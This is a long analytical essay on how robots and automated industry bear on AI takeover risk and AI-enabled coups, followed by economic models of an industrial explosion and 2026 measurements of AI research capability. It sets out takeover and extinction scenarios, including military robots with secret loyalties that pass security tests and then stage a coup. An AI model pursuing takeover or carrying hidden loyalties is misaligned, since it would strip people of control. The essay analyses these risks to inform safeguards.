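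Robots matter least to an AI far more capable than humans, because it would have many other options. They could matter a great deal to an AI about as capable as its opponents, because it would have to win through numbers and allies, and a poorly protected robot fleet might decide the contest. Before such fleets grow large, buyers have good reason to insist on secure software updates and off switches that work without a network.

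### Extinction and the number of people AI needs

AI systems seem to need more machinery to kill everyone than to take control. Cotra argues that they could not outlast humanity until they became self-sufficient. If so, progress in robots largely determines how long people are protected from extinction.

In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, the economics writer Noah Smith treats the need for physical control as a barrier to AI dispensing with people. To do so safely, an AI would have to be self-sufficient, which would give it control over its own reproduction, as humans have always had over theirs. Smith considers robotics "still fairly rudimentary" and expects AI to need people as its agents in the physical world for years. He thinks AI also lacks abilities such as long memory. He wants some people to start working on defences now, while there is time.

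The barrier could weaken long before it disappeared, as AI came to need fewer people. Cotra guesses that it needs tens of millions today. If the number were 20 million, an AI would need the cooperation of one in every 400 of the world's eight billion people. Those workers would need food, housing and a reason to turn up for work, and a strike by electricians or chip engineers could stop the whole system. If the AI needed only 5,000 people, it could look for the most willing or most frightened 5,000 on Earth. Even if only one person in 100,000 agreed to help, it would have 80,000 to choose from.

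Those people would also need to have the right skills and be in the right places. In conversation with Lee, Cotra imagines millions of robots doing most of the work and a few thousand people filling the gaps, as in nearly automatic factories where somebody still carries parts from one machine to the next. Lee doubts that so few people would be enough. If AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, he says, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines cannot. He thinks a society run by AI would need far more than a thousand people, probably tens of millions. If a thousand bodies were enough, he adds, AI could use humanoid robots that broke down every week and just replace them.

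Lee also doubts that AI would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable. Chip factories already struggle to meet demand from AI companies. She also expects AI to become general enough to learn unfamiliar tasks by trial and error, even if it does them badly at first.

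Both are partly guessing about work that nobody has counted, so Cotra suggests mapping it. Researchers could record what people and robots each do at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, then do the same for power stations and the rest of the chain. They would also have to decide how large an AI population the workers must support, since an AI willing to run on fewer chips, with a store of spares, could manage for some time with far fewer people. Funders could use the map to see which robots to worry about. A robot that repairs chip-making equipment, unlike one that folds laundry, reduces the number of people AI needs.

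But, as Cotra warns, people could lose control while AI still needed them. Christiano says anyone who then tried to stop the AI systems would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The systems could keep people alive to work for them. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, but he would regard the takeover as the end of human self-determination even if nobody died. A low risk of extinction would therefore not justify waiting to prepare for superintelligence.

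An attacker might also not care whether AI survived. Smith's greatest fear is a human terrorist who strips the safeguards from an AI and uses it to design a hundred deadly viruses, then to break into automated laboratories that would make and release them. He does not know whether this is possible, but he thinks it would be easier than hunting people down with an army of robots. The plan still needs machines that can do physical work, but they are laboratory machines, which a count of humanoid robots would miss.

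Smith also considers mass starvation. Almost all farm machinery in rich countries runs on software, and he expects AI to write most of that software soon. A rogue AI could then disable the machines, and people would begin to starve within weeks. Smith ranks this below the viruses because he expects competing companies to have separate AI systems, so people could probably use one to repair the damage done by another. That reassurance fails if the systems work together, as Karnofsky's scenario assumes.

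Smith also argues, more hopefully, that smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful, so he expects an AI capable of running the physical world to see coexistence as a better choice than genocide. The comparison with humans is weak because human societies keep the peace partly because they want each other's trade and fear each other's armies, and a self-sufficient AI might have neither reason.

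### Robot soldiers and human usurpers

A human dictator also depends on other people. Soldiers have to fire, police have to make arrests, and officials have to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup in Moscow collapsed within days. Robot soldiers and police would remove this check. Cotra's way of counting also applies to a usurper, because the fewer people he needs, the easier it is to find enough.

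Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. They warned that a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him instead of to the law. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into military robots, which would pass every security test and then carry out a coup once an army had deployed them. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use the AI's superhuman skill at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power until the group could seize the state.

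Such a coup does not require an AI with goals of its own, since the robots might do exactly what their owner wanted. Research that makes AI more obedient would not prevent it and could even make it easier. A coup could also happen before superintelligence exists, which makes it a stronger reason to address robots early than fears about rogue AI are.

A reader commenting on Noahpinion suggests that once machines can do all physical and mental work, ordinary people would be a cost to the leaders of a successful coup rather than a source of profit. Rulers have often put up with demands for rights and public services because they needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers. A ruler who needed none of them would have less reason to compromise.

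However, someone trying to seize power would not need human-level robots. Patrolling a street or firing on a crowd takes far fewer skills than climbing a pole and splicing a cable, so cheap armed drones could create much of this danger years earlier. A funder who used human-level robots as the milestone would prepare too late.

Some routes to a coup hardly involve robots. A leader with exclusive access to superhuman hacking and persuasion might gain power through blackmail, propaganda and ordinary human followers. A robot's loyalty also comes from its software, so an audit for hidden loyalties would be as useful for an AI that drafts government orders as for one that controls a tank. Much of the work that would prevent a robot coup is therefore work on AI in general. It would also help against rogue AI, because a commander who hands everything over to machines may one day find that they ignore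 orders.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI developers make and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share access to the strongest systems among several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These measures have to come early. Before the army places its first large order for robots, a parliament can require that its robot forces obey the law. If it waits until one person controls those forces, it may no longer be able to impose that requirement.

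That is a good reason to act on military and police robots now, even for people mainly worried about superintelligence. A leader who seized power with robots would also decide how his country built more advanced AI, and he might not allow anyone to tell him it was unsafe.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

The last argument is that superintelligence cannot come first because general intelligence needs a body. People learn what "heavy" means by lifting things and what "slippery" means by falling over. In *Taming AI*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Jones (2026) describes human intelligence as embodied, situated and bound up with consequence and responsibility. But even if human intelligence needs a body, AI may not need one, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

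In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described what he called the symbol grounding problem. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. They would pass from one meaningless string of symbols to another without learning what any of them referred to. Harnad argued that symbols must at some point connect to things that a creature or machine can perceive and handle. On this view, an AI that has only processed text is in the same position as the dictionary reader, while a robot could connect its symbols to the things it perceives and handles.

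In the conversation between Cotra and Lee, their interviewer Clara Collier summarises Rodney Brooks's view that engineers do not yet have the sensors to record the touch signals behind human dexterity. If he is right, developers cannot simply collect the missing data and train a model on it. Collier also gives the usual reply that robots may manage with different senses, much as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

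If general intelligence needs a body, dangerous general AI is likely to appear first in robotics laboratories, and safety researchers who watch only chatbots might miss it. Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, have drawn attention to Chinese interest in embodied AI as a route to general intelligence.

Recent progress makes it hard to believe that a body is necessary for the abilities that matter most to safety. According to BetaKit, Christiano argued in his second lecture that AI had produced more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had. He thinks machine learning is a lot like mathematics and could see similar gains, though it is messier and depends more on scarce computing power. According to a summary that appears alongside 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks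 inside Anthropic and found that the company's AI was improving twice as fast as the year before, largely because AI was doing the work.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check a formal proof, and there is no comparable way to check whether a nurse has lifted a patient comfortably out of bed. The METR investigation covered a single company, which redacted much of the report. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether AI can master every human skill without a body. They are much better evidence that it can help design its successors, since that work is mostly writing code, running experiments on computers and reading the results.

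Someone can believe that full human understanding requires a body and still expect a bodiless AI to surpass the people who build AI. That AI could then help engineers solve the remaining problems in robotics. But if the argument from embodiment is right, the most advanced robots are early versions of the general AI that safety researchers fear, so work on them would be preparation for superintelligence rather than an alternative to it.

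### Whether superintelligence should come before robots

If robots make takeover easier, it might seem better for superintelligence to arrive before they spread, and one commenter in an online discussion of AI takeover concluded roughly this. The commenter expects AI to improve slowly while armies and factories give it more and more control, until it needs little strategic skill to take over. In that case, a pause in AI research might mean that superintelligence arrives five to ten years from now in a world full of robots, perhaps during a war between autonomous weapons. The commenter would be tempted to have it arrive within a year or two instead, running on today's hardware.

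Delay also gives people time to prepare, so the conclusion depends on whether preparation lowers the risk more than robot deployment raises it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence today would carry a 30% risk of takeover, that each year of preparation removes a tenth of the remaining risk, and that each year of robot deployment adds two percentage points.

| Years of delay | Risk after preparation | Extra risk from robots | Total risk |
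|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 0 points | 30.0% |
| 2 | 24.3% | 4 points | 28.3% |
| 4 | 19.7% | 8 points | 27.7% |
| 10 | 10.5% | 20 points | 30.5% |

With these numbers, the best delay is about four years. After that, another year of preparation removes less than two points of risk, because less remains, while robots still add two. A ten-year delay would be slightly worse than none. If preparation didn't reduce risk at all, every year of waiting would add risk and the commenter would be right. If robots added only half a point a year, a ten-year delay would cut the total risk to about 15.5%.

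The example assumes, perhaps unrealistically, that robots keep spreading while AI research stands still. Cotra thinks poor AI holds today's robots back more than poor bodies do, and if she is right, a pause in AI research would slow robots too. Governments could also restrict the most dangerous machines directly, for instance by requiring a human decision before any weapon fires. That would reduce the extra risk from robots without giving up any time for preparation.

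If superintelligence came first, robots might soon follow. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that superintelligent systems would invest heavily in robotics once their inability to act in the physical world began to limit them. He thinks they could create a robot economy within months, partly by converting car factories. On that view, getting superintelligence first would give people only a few extra months in which AI still needed their help. Those months would be valuable if people recognised the danger and refused to build the robots, but a persuasive AI, or one that offered large profits, might make refusal unlikely.

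A delay can also fail if someone steals the system being held back. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes Christiano's worry that a company might build very powerful AI, postpone its release for safety reasons and then lose it to thieves. The company would then be in a close race with someone even less able to handle the system safely. Mowshowitz agrees that theft could matter a great deal, though he thinks people worry far too much about rivals catching up during a pause. Any slowdown therefore needs better security early on. Pausing before building a dangerous system is also safer than pausing afterwards, because there is less to steal.

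Christiano gives superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if developers do not slow down, which also changes the comparison. The commenter was weighing a year or two against five to ten years, long enough for robots to fill factories and armies. If superintelligence would otherwise come next year, a two-year delay would triple the time to prepare, while comparatively few robots would enter service. Someone who fears robots therefore has very little reason to oppose a short pause, though they have some reason to oppose a long one that leaves robot armies unregulated.

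## Economic models of how fast robots could multiply

How much robots could help a hostile AI or a usurper depends partly on how quickly factories could build them. Kokotajlo thought superintelligent systems could create a robot economy within months. Two economic models calculate how fast this could happen from the price of machines and the output of factories. They describe an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows rapidly because automated factories and robots build more of themselves.

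Today, a firm that keeps buying machines eventually runs out of people to operate them, so each extra machine adds less output than the last. Robots able to do all the physical work would remove that limit, because factories could build the robots needed to run them. Doubling the number of factories and robots would double the rate at which they could build more, so growth would compound for as long as energy and materials allowed.

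### Forethought's three stages

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages. They call their work a rough research note.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work but AI directs them. A builder might wear a phone, and an AI watching through its camera would tell him what to do next. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains. Better instructions might double the output of the average worker, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better management might triple output, because top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI might move into manual work and double the number of manual workers. Together these gains would multiply output by twelve, which they round down to about ten.

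That estimate is probably too high. Top firms often have better equipment as well as better managers, and an AI's advice would not give other firms the same machines. Ten times the output would also take far more steel, electricity and tools, which the workers would have to produce first. But even doubling output would give AI much more physical capacity without any new robots.

In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the human workers. Together, the machines could reproduce the whole system without any robot having to build a copy of itself. For example, one factory might make motors and another the machine tools for the motor factory. Forethought measures the speed of this growth by how long the number of robots takes to double. The most recent doubling took six years.

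The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines that build things almost atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks, because smaller things are faster to build and because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Fruit flies prove that something with a brain and moving parts can multiply that fast, but they are much weaker evidence that engineers could make machines that do so and can also build power stations.

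### Two estimates of the first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time of self-building robots in two ways. Both assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control it.

One estimate of the doubling time compares the value of what factories produce with the value of their physical capital. A factory worth $1 billion that makes $1 billion of new equipment a year can double the stock of equipment in a year. US manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which gives a doubling time of about 2.1 years. (The note prints both figures in billions, evidently a slip that doesn't affect the ratio.) This calculation ignores human labour, which makes up roughly half of production costs, but automated factories could also run day and night. Davidson and Hadshar expect the longer hours to outweigh the missing costs.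 They then suppose that very capable AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to between six months and a year.

The other estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot could earn back the cost of its construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night might do three times as much work, and expert control might double that, which would make its work worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, the robot would pay for itself in five months.

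Davidson and Hadshar consider five months too short. A robot's $100,000 price covers only a small share of the cost of the factory, which the owner might spread over ten years. If robots had to double in two years, their earnings would have to cover new factories in a fifth of the time, so the factory part of the price would be five times higher. A robot would earn $480,000 in those two years, which would nearly cover a fivefold increase even if its entire price were factory cost. Doubling in five months would also require building factories in weeks instead of one to two years. These problems lengthen the estimate to one or two years. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that half of construction costs go on human thinking. Cheap AI might save that half, which brings the estimate back to about a year.

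In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a similar calculation. They assume a $100,000 robot that costs $25,000 a year to run and works five times as many hours as a human earning $50,000 a year. It would pay for itself in under six months. They add that robots might multiply faster than this implies, since the high return would attract outside investment.

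These estimates agree partly because they share the optimistic assumption that the robot can do any manual job as well as a person. They also value its work at today's wages, which might fall if robots were plentiful. Forethought gives about a year in one place and "a few years" in another. The longer figure seems safer for planning, because sales of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars took about two years to double even when demand was strong.

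Growth could then speed up as engineers learned to make robots more cheaply. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after the number of robots has doubled one to five times. If it takes three doublings, as in the economy as a whole, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each. There would be 64 times as many robots after four and a half years, instead of the six years it would take without any learning.

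### Binder's model of a whole economy

Robots also need mines, steelworks and power stations, and any of these could limit how fast they multiply. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, includes them in his model in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity and ore aluminium smelters use. Companion tables list the machines and buildings that each industry owns.

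The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, to within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it put everything it made into making more. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's technical series on the same model, sets out the calculation. If nobody consumes anything, the output of every industry has to satisfy

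x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry. Ax is the materials and services that industries use up, Dx is what they need to replace worn-out machines and buildings, and gBx is the new equipment they need to grow at rate g. Binder looks for the largest g that balances the equation for every industry at once. Only one mix of industries can sustain that rate.

As a simplified example, suppose an economy makes a single product, and each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and wears out 5 cents of equipment. That leaves 45 cents for expansion. If it takes 80 cents of equipment to produce a dollar a year, the economy can grow by 45/80, or about 56% a year, and double in roughly 15 months. These numbers are invented, but they give a growth rate close to one of Binder's.

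Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year by reinvesting nearly all of it. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, and so would the goods and services left for people. The table shows the doubling times implied by the growth rates in his series, and each row adds an obstacle to those above it.

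| What the calculation includes | Factories keep today's hours | Factories run day and night, with maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consuming part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

With all the obstacles included, doubling takes two to three years, so 20 months is towards the fast end of Binder's results. Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he lets firms change how they make things and gets a doubling time of four to eight months, before allowing for consumption.

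Binder also calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in about six weeks if it worked around the clock, replacing labor that costs $30 an hour, or $720 a day. That is much sooner than Davidson and Hadshar's five months, mainly because Binder expects mass production to make robots cheaper. But the number of robots could not double every six weeks, because making more of them would also require new factories, metals and power. In the fastest-growing economy he models, robot manufacturing is only 1.4% of output, while construction and machinery together make up more than a third.

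Binder says that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computer chips would not affect growth much, but in his technical series, making robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 at today's factory hours. He also relies on a rough estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and the highest plausible figure is ten thousand times the lowest. In reply to a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, though he expects them to fall quickly.

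### From today's economy to the fast-growing one

The yearly doubling applies to an economy already organised for growth. Today's economy produces too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and metal, to grow that fast. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition to such an economy while keeping people's consumption at its present level.

He uses energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size, since everything needs energy and power stations are slow to build. In his model, energy production takes about 4.3 years to double at today's factory hours, then two more to double again. Running factories day and night cuts the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays bring it back to about four. There would be tens of millions of robots within the first few years.

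Davidson and Hadshar suggest that converting existing factories would speed up the early years, but Binder finds that reusing old buildings and equipment would make energy production double at most a few months sooner, because people still need most of what exists and houses are little use for building factories. Investors would not need to commit much of the economy. In a simplified version of Binder's model, investing 0.1% of national income in automated production doubles total output in about twelve years, compared with about five years for 13%.

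In Binder's transition model, a planner always invests in the right industry at the right time. Real investors would make mistakes, build too many of some factories and wait to see whether the robots worked, which would lengthen the transition. But the economy may have more automation by the time AGI arrives, which would shorten it.

### Why both models put AGI first

Binder assumes that AGI already exists and costs no more than the workers it replaces. He calls his estimate conservative because it leaves out superintelligence and any other new technology. That description is fair for the speed of growth, but his starting point is a very large assumption, since nobody yet sells a $30,000 robot that can do any manual job.

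Binder thinks AGI would make such robots possible because remote work already requires many of the same skills. An AI that could do every job at a screen would have mastered spatial reasoning and real-time control, so it could operate machinery too. He also argues that a skilled controller can do a lot with a crude hand. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and people with split-hook artificial hands, which have two stiff fingers and no sense of touch, can farm and weld.

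Forethought gives other reasons for expecting AI to automate thinking before physical work. Companies have plenty of documents and recordings of office work to train AI on, while data about physical work is expensive to collect. Physical jobs are also more varied than AI research. Once a company has trained a good AI, it can run millions of copies, but it would need years to manufacture millions of robots. AI software doubles in efficiency every year or less, while Davidson and Hadshar think robot technology takes one to four years.

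These are good reasons to expect full automation of thinking before full automation of physical work, but warehouses or armies could still use large numbers of limited robots before AGI. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people, directed by AI, to help build the first capable general-purpose robots, so growth would start fairly gradually.

### If AI needs factories to keep improving

AI might design better AI until it far exceeded human ability, while most factories stayed as they were. But it might run short of computing power first. In that case, AI progress would accelerate only once AI and robots had also automated the making of chips, power stations and factories. The change could still take only a few years, but people outside AI companies would see factories being built before AI became vastly superhuman.

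*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides the process into three feedback loops in which AI improves something that helps make better AI.

| Feedback loop | What AI automates | Main delay | Chance that it could keep accelerating alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | Months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Research at chip companies | Many months to produce the new chips | About 65% |
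| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining | Years to build a factory | About 80% |

A loop accelerates if doubling the effort more than doubles the output, because each improvement then arrives sooner than the last. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The threshold for acceleration is one, so the evidence is consistent with either a software explosion or progress that slows down. For chip production, twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and factories, and any improvement in their design would push the loop past the threshold. The three loops together have about a 90% chance of accelerating. All these percentages are rough judgments that do not account for regulation or war.

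The authors expect the loops to start in the order shown, since software needs no physical work and chip production needs advanced robots. In their gradual scenario, software and chip design are not enough on their own. AI progress starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and speeds up as machines take over chip production, until AI is doubling in power within months. In that case, significantly superhuman AI would come only after long delays and a great deal of new industry. In their rapid scenario, a software explosion takes months and produces technology that speeds up factory construction.

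The scenario affects which milestones could serve as warnings. In the rapid scenario, superintelligence could exist before the first fully automated chip factory opened. In the gradual scenario, automated mines and chip factories would come first, and governments could slow the growth of AI by limiting these facilities. Cotra and Lee discuss a middle path in which companies automate software and physical production at the same time. Cotra's forecasts of self-sufficient AI depend on companies doing both at once.

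### Objections to fast growth

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* is the most direct challenge to the step from AGI to robots. It criticises writers on the intelligence explosion for tending to assume that a superintelligent AI would simply "solve robotics". A program can test a new training method for a chatbot on a computer, but a new method for a robot needs expensive real-world trials. Google once kept a group of robot arms practising around the clock to collect data, then closed the project. Simulation may help robots learn to plan and make large movements, but it is much less promising for delicate finger control.

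Even with perfect software, robots would still have poor hands. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can lift nine. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, compared with 94 sensors in a robot hand made by the Chinese company Unitree. The British research agency ARIA is funding artificial skins and muscles to narrow the gap. AI could suggest better materials or places for the sensors, but someone would still have to test whether a new skin survived a month of hard use.

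A reader of the article replied that people learn to operate a remote-controlled robot within hours, so a very capable AI should do at least as well. This weakens the argument about data, since the AI could learn to use an unfamiliar body much as a person does. It is a weaker reply to the argument about hands. Inference Magazine accepts that better control of existing hardware would make some jobs possible, but not all of them. Binder's model doesn't require robots to do every job, because its growth depends mainly on construction, machining and assembly. Engineers could also redesign tools to fit directly onto a robot's arm instead of copying human fingers.

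Durability is a more serious problem for Binder's figures. Lee worries about a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week. At $30 an hour, a $30,000 robot would earn about $5,000 in that week. If it needed only a cheap new motor, it might still be worth using, but if the whole robot needed replacing, it would never pay for itself. Durability tests would therefore be better evidence about this route to fast growth than videos of robots performing new tasks.

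### Delays, shortages and missing workers

Construction delays slow growth without stopping it. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. If factories run day and night and building materials wait an average of two years before becoming useful, the economy in Binder's model still doubles in about a year and a half. But averages can hide a shortage of one essential item. Commenters on *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked whether the most advanced computer chips might limit growth, since their supply chain is complicated and slow to expand. Binder doubted it because chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but he admitted that he had not looked at chips in detail and that his broader categories might hide a chip shortage.

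Raw materials seem less of an obstacle. Mining is only about 1% of output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Oil would run short by the time the economy had grown about fourfold. Switching to solar or nuclear power at the costs expected for 2030 would lengthen the doubling time from about 0.9 years to about 1.4 or 1.5.

Another objection is that some tasks may resist automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before workers ran out, because everyone freed from the other 19 could do the one that remained. That would take a little over four doublings, and he expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then. The reply works if the remaining job is carrying boxes, but it is weaker if the job takes long training, such as repairing a chip-making machine, or is in a remote mine.

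One commenter asked who would buy so many goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, most of the output is machinery and factories, not consumer goods. Companies could buy the machinery and factories to stay ahead of competitors, and governments could do so to stay ahead of rival states. This suggests that fast growth could find buyers, but it doesn't prove that people would choose to reinvest half or more of what they made.

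Governments could also forbid it, though Binder doubts that they could stop an industrial explosion altogether, because any country that allowed the robots would soon grow much richer than those that refused. A two-year lead would give it four times their output. This is a fairly strong argument against relying on a permanent worldwide ban, but temporary rules can still be useful. In the early years, an automated economy would need chips from a supply chain concentrated in a few places, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Those governments could set safety conditions on sales to any country that wanted to build factories without workers.

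### If robots are a consequence of advanced AI

The models estimate how fast production might grow once AI and robots could do all the work, but not when or whether that will happen. Many economists expect AI to add only a little to growth, and Binder thinks they are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen. Their disagreement with him is therefore mostly about what AI and robots will be able to do, which input-output tables from 2017 cannot settle. Binder says nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That 20-year gap is far larger than the difference between a one-year and a three-year doubling time.

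If capable robots come after AGI, a boom in robot building would be a late warning of superintelligence. A funder who waited for the boom before supporting research on controlling superintelligence might find that AI had already taken over the research at AI companies or, in the rapid scenario, that superintelligence already existed.

The same order would mean that AI still needed people for some time after AGI. Binder's figure of four years for the first doubling of energy production suggests that this period could last years rather than weeks, unless AI found a faster route such as nanotechnology. But it would protect people less as it went on, because tens of millions of robots could enter service within the first few years. Governments would do better to set conditions for automated mines, power stations and robot factories before that growth began. If production doubled every year, a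 rule introduced three years late would have to cover eight times as much industry.

A small effort may be enough to improve research on the industrial explosion, because so few people work on it. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, estimates that it gets about 1% as much attention as the intelligence explosion, though this is presumably a guess. A small team could map the work done in chip factories and power stations, as Cotra suggested, and also note which of their machines an automated economy would struggle to replace. That research would be most valuable in the gradual scenario, where control of those machines could also slow the arrival of superintelligence. Research on keeping control of AI systems that design their successors would be needed in both the gradual and the rapid scenario, but in the rapid one it would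 have to be ready before the robots were.

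## Measured progress in AI and in robots

The economic models assume AI and robots that can do every job, so they cannot show how close either is to that point. Measurements from 2026 help, though they are much better for AI than for robots. AI could finish some programming tasks that take a person about a working week, and it was doing a growing share of the work at AI companies. Robots could outrun any human, but in the best-documented trial they failed about half the time at simple household tasks.

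### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a person would need. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and times them. It then gives an AI six attempts at each task and fits a curve showing how the AI's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

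A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the AI usually finishes several times faster. Its chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be well above or below 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

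*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the growth in the length of tasks AI models can do, measured by how long the tasks take a programmer. The model behind the original ChatGPT could do tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached four minutes in March 2023, GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

The 12-hour figure is about as high as that version of the test could measure, and it is very uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives METR's range as 5 to 61 hours. To find an upper limit, METR needs tasks that the AI fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those (METR, 2026). When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, METR warned that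 measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a harder test that METR published in November. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on the news site The Information. The length of task that the best models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold rise in a year. These figures are second-hand and come without a stated margin of error, so the working week is best read as a rough estimate.

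Time horizons are much shorter when the AI has to be reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success, but only about 70 minutes at 80%. A company could accept a 50% success rate if it can easily check the results, but it would need higher reliability to leave the AI unsupervised.

METR's older tasks also came with complete instructions and answers that a computer could check. Its November update added tasks that require judgment of the kind needed to fully automate AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

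### How much AI research AI does

AI companies have begun to publish their own measurements of real work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) explains that the term means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's staff rarely assigned it high-level planning.

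Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported success rates for agents, AI programs that work through a task in many steps. In March, agents completed 23% of tasks of two to four hours without help, and in October they completed 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%, so the "intern" still failed at most of these longer tasks unless somebody stepped in. Success rates also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs a model for its users.

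Some of the improvement may have come from researchers changing which tasks they hand to the agents, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) points out. OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas for its recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, some had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, and one credited it with key insights. A handful of interviews is weak evidence, but success rates mostly don't measure where ideas come from.

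Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research that Claude leads under human supervision, which it put at 26% for August 2026. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the number is more useful for tracking Anthropic's progress than for comparing companies.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests badly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's older test give task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to each task, while an expert who knew the project might need as little as a tenth of the time. Adjusting for this would still leave a three- or fourfold gap, presumably because real work is messier.

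Naam's figures are a good reason not to read a time horizon as the length of job an AI can take over. They are less informative about how much AI speeds up research. Infobae reports that two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once during peak use. If results are quick to check, a researcher running four agents can discard three failures and keep the one success.

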